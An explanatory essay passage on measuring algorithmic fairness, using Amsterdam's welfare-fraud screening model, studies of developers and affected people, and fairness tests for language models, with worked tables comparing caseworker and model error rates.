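A designer can use the list of traps as questions, but the answers won't settle how to choose which applications to check, since caseworkers also misjudge people. Amsterdam tried to address some of the traps. It planned to train staff not to trust the score too much, and a flag only led an official to look again. The city gave less attention to solutionism. De Zwart asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

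### Substantive fairness

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) proposes an alternative called substantive fairness. Green calls the usual approach formal fairness because it judges a single decision in isolation. Substantive fairness also considers the inequalities that give groups different risks and the harm the decision does to people with high scores.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. A relational reform reduces the inequality behind the risks, for instance by improving housing and healthcare in places where arrests are common. A structural reform lowers the stakes of the decision. In the earlier sentencing example, people who would not have reoffended served an average of 0.9 months longer in one group than in the other. If courts gave flagged defendants one extra month instead of six, the difference would fall to 0.15 months, even if the predictions stayed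 the same.

The mathematical conflict between fairness measures remains for any prediction that courts still make, but it does less harm. Green would first decide which reforms are needed to address the inequality, and only then ask whether an algorithm can help.

But the people who design a model seldom control the policy. Amsterdam says national law obliges municipalities to punish welfare recipients and limits how far the city can trust them. City officials could not change that law, but they still had to choose which applications to investigate. Green's approach gives them a reason to limit the consequences of a flag, and perhaps to refuse the project, but not a way to choose between two screening methods.

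In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) found a similar division between disciplines. They read 45 literature reviews on software engineering and 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how results are distributed, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the software. The 25 articles focused on historical inequality and power. The contrast is partly due to the search method, since they deliberately looked for critiques of engineers' approaches.

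### What developers and affected people do

Many developers hardly use fairness metrics, though critics often assume that they rely on them too much. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI, with experience in 23 countries. Only one described using metrics to work out what a system's fairness requirements should be. Ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements.

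Several participants confused fairness with accuracy. One said of a covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Others thought of fairness mainly as balanced data, which can help but doesn't show how a finished model treats people. Participants often put deadlines, performance and missing features ahead of fairness. The sample is small, but the recruitment messages didn't mention fairness, so most participants probably weren't fairness enthusiasts. For teams like these, even a simple comparison of error rates would be an improvement.

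People affected by a system may want to measure something else altogether. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to judge a model based on the German credit data. Participants first described fairness in their own words and then turned their ideas into tests with the help of software and a researcher. They produced 47 criteria:

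| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules about which inputs the model may use, and how much weight they get | 18 |
| An existing fairness metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |

Of the 15 criteria built on a single existing metric, few concerned legally protected traits. One was about age and one about sex. Another participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of approval as other workers with good credit. One rule barred the model from using sex, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had a telephone.

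A developer can't adopt such rules and call the model fair, because removing an input often leaves proxies for it. The participants may still legitimately object to a lender judging them by their telephone, even if approval rates don't change. The eighteen participants were recruited through a university and don't represent borrowers in general, and they saw eight standard metrics before writing their own criteria. But the study shows that people without training can state precise requirements that a standard audit would miss.

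Consultation also doesn't give people a say in whether the system goes ahead. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was "disproportionate". It asked the city to stop the experiment, but the city continued.

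### Language models without a fixed task

Most fairness metrics assume a known group and a decision that can be compared with an outcome. A general-purpose language model may draft a reference in one conversation and explain a medical result in the next, so there is often no decision to count as a false positive. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Jacy Reese Anthis, Kristian Lum and colleagues argued that the standard frameworks either don't apply to such a model or become unmanageable, given the number of groups, tasks and settings. Developers also can't simply delete protected attributes, because ordinary text is full of clues to them.

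A good result on one task is also weak evidence of fairness on another, as the hiring studies showed with interviews and salaries. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommended testing models in particular settings, with the people affected, and holding developers responsible for making this possible. When an employer uses a language model to accept or reject applicants, the usual metrics apply because there are again groups and decisions to compare. Open-ended uses are harder because people may disagree about what a fair answer would be.

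Treating every group identically can be a mistake. Angelina Wang and colleagues gave the example of compulsory military service in the United States, where the law treats men and women differently, so a model that tells both they have the same obligations is wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), they wrote about 16,000 questions in eight sets, some testing facts and others values. They measured how often a model distinguished between groups when it should have, and how often the distinctions it made were warranted.

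Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that common methods of reducing bias could backfire by making models ignore differences that mattered. Newer models may do better, but a test that rewards identical answers will still penalise a model for correctly describing who is subject to the military draft. For questions about values, somebody also has to decide which differences should matter before anyone can score the answers.

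### What metrics do well

Metrics are useful for revealing disparities that nobody had noticed. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers in the same way as its model, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Metrics also let people compare options, provided they look at more than the gap. Suppose a city has 500 Dutch and 500 non-Dutch applicants:

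| | Dutch applicants wrongly investigated | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly investigated | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 22 | 16 | 38 | 6 |
| Model | 12 | 18 | 30 | 6 |

The two methods have gaps of the same size, in opposite directions. With the model, the city wrongly investigates eight fewer people overall but two more non-Dutch applicants. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the city cares about the total and about adding to the burden on a group that has already suffered discrimination. The city can't settle this from the numbers alone, but without them it might not realise that it has a choice to make.

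In Amsterdam, the team had to decide whether to spread needless investigations evenly or to make a flag equally reliable for every group. By choosing the false positive share, it put that value judgement in writing, where others could dispute it. Elected city councillors had little chance to do so, because they learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.
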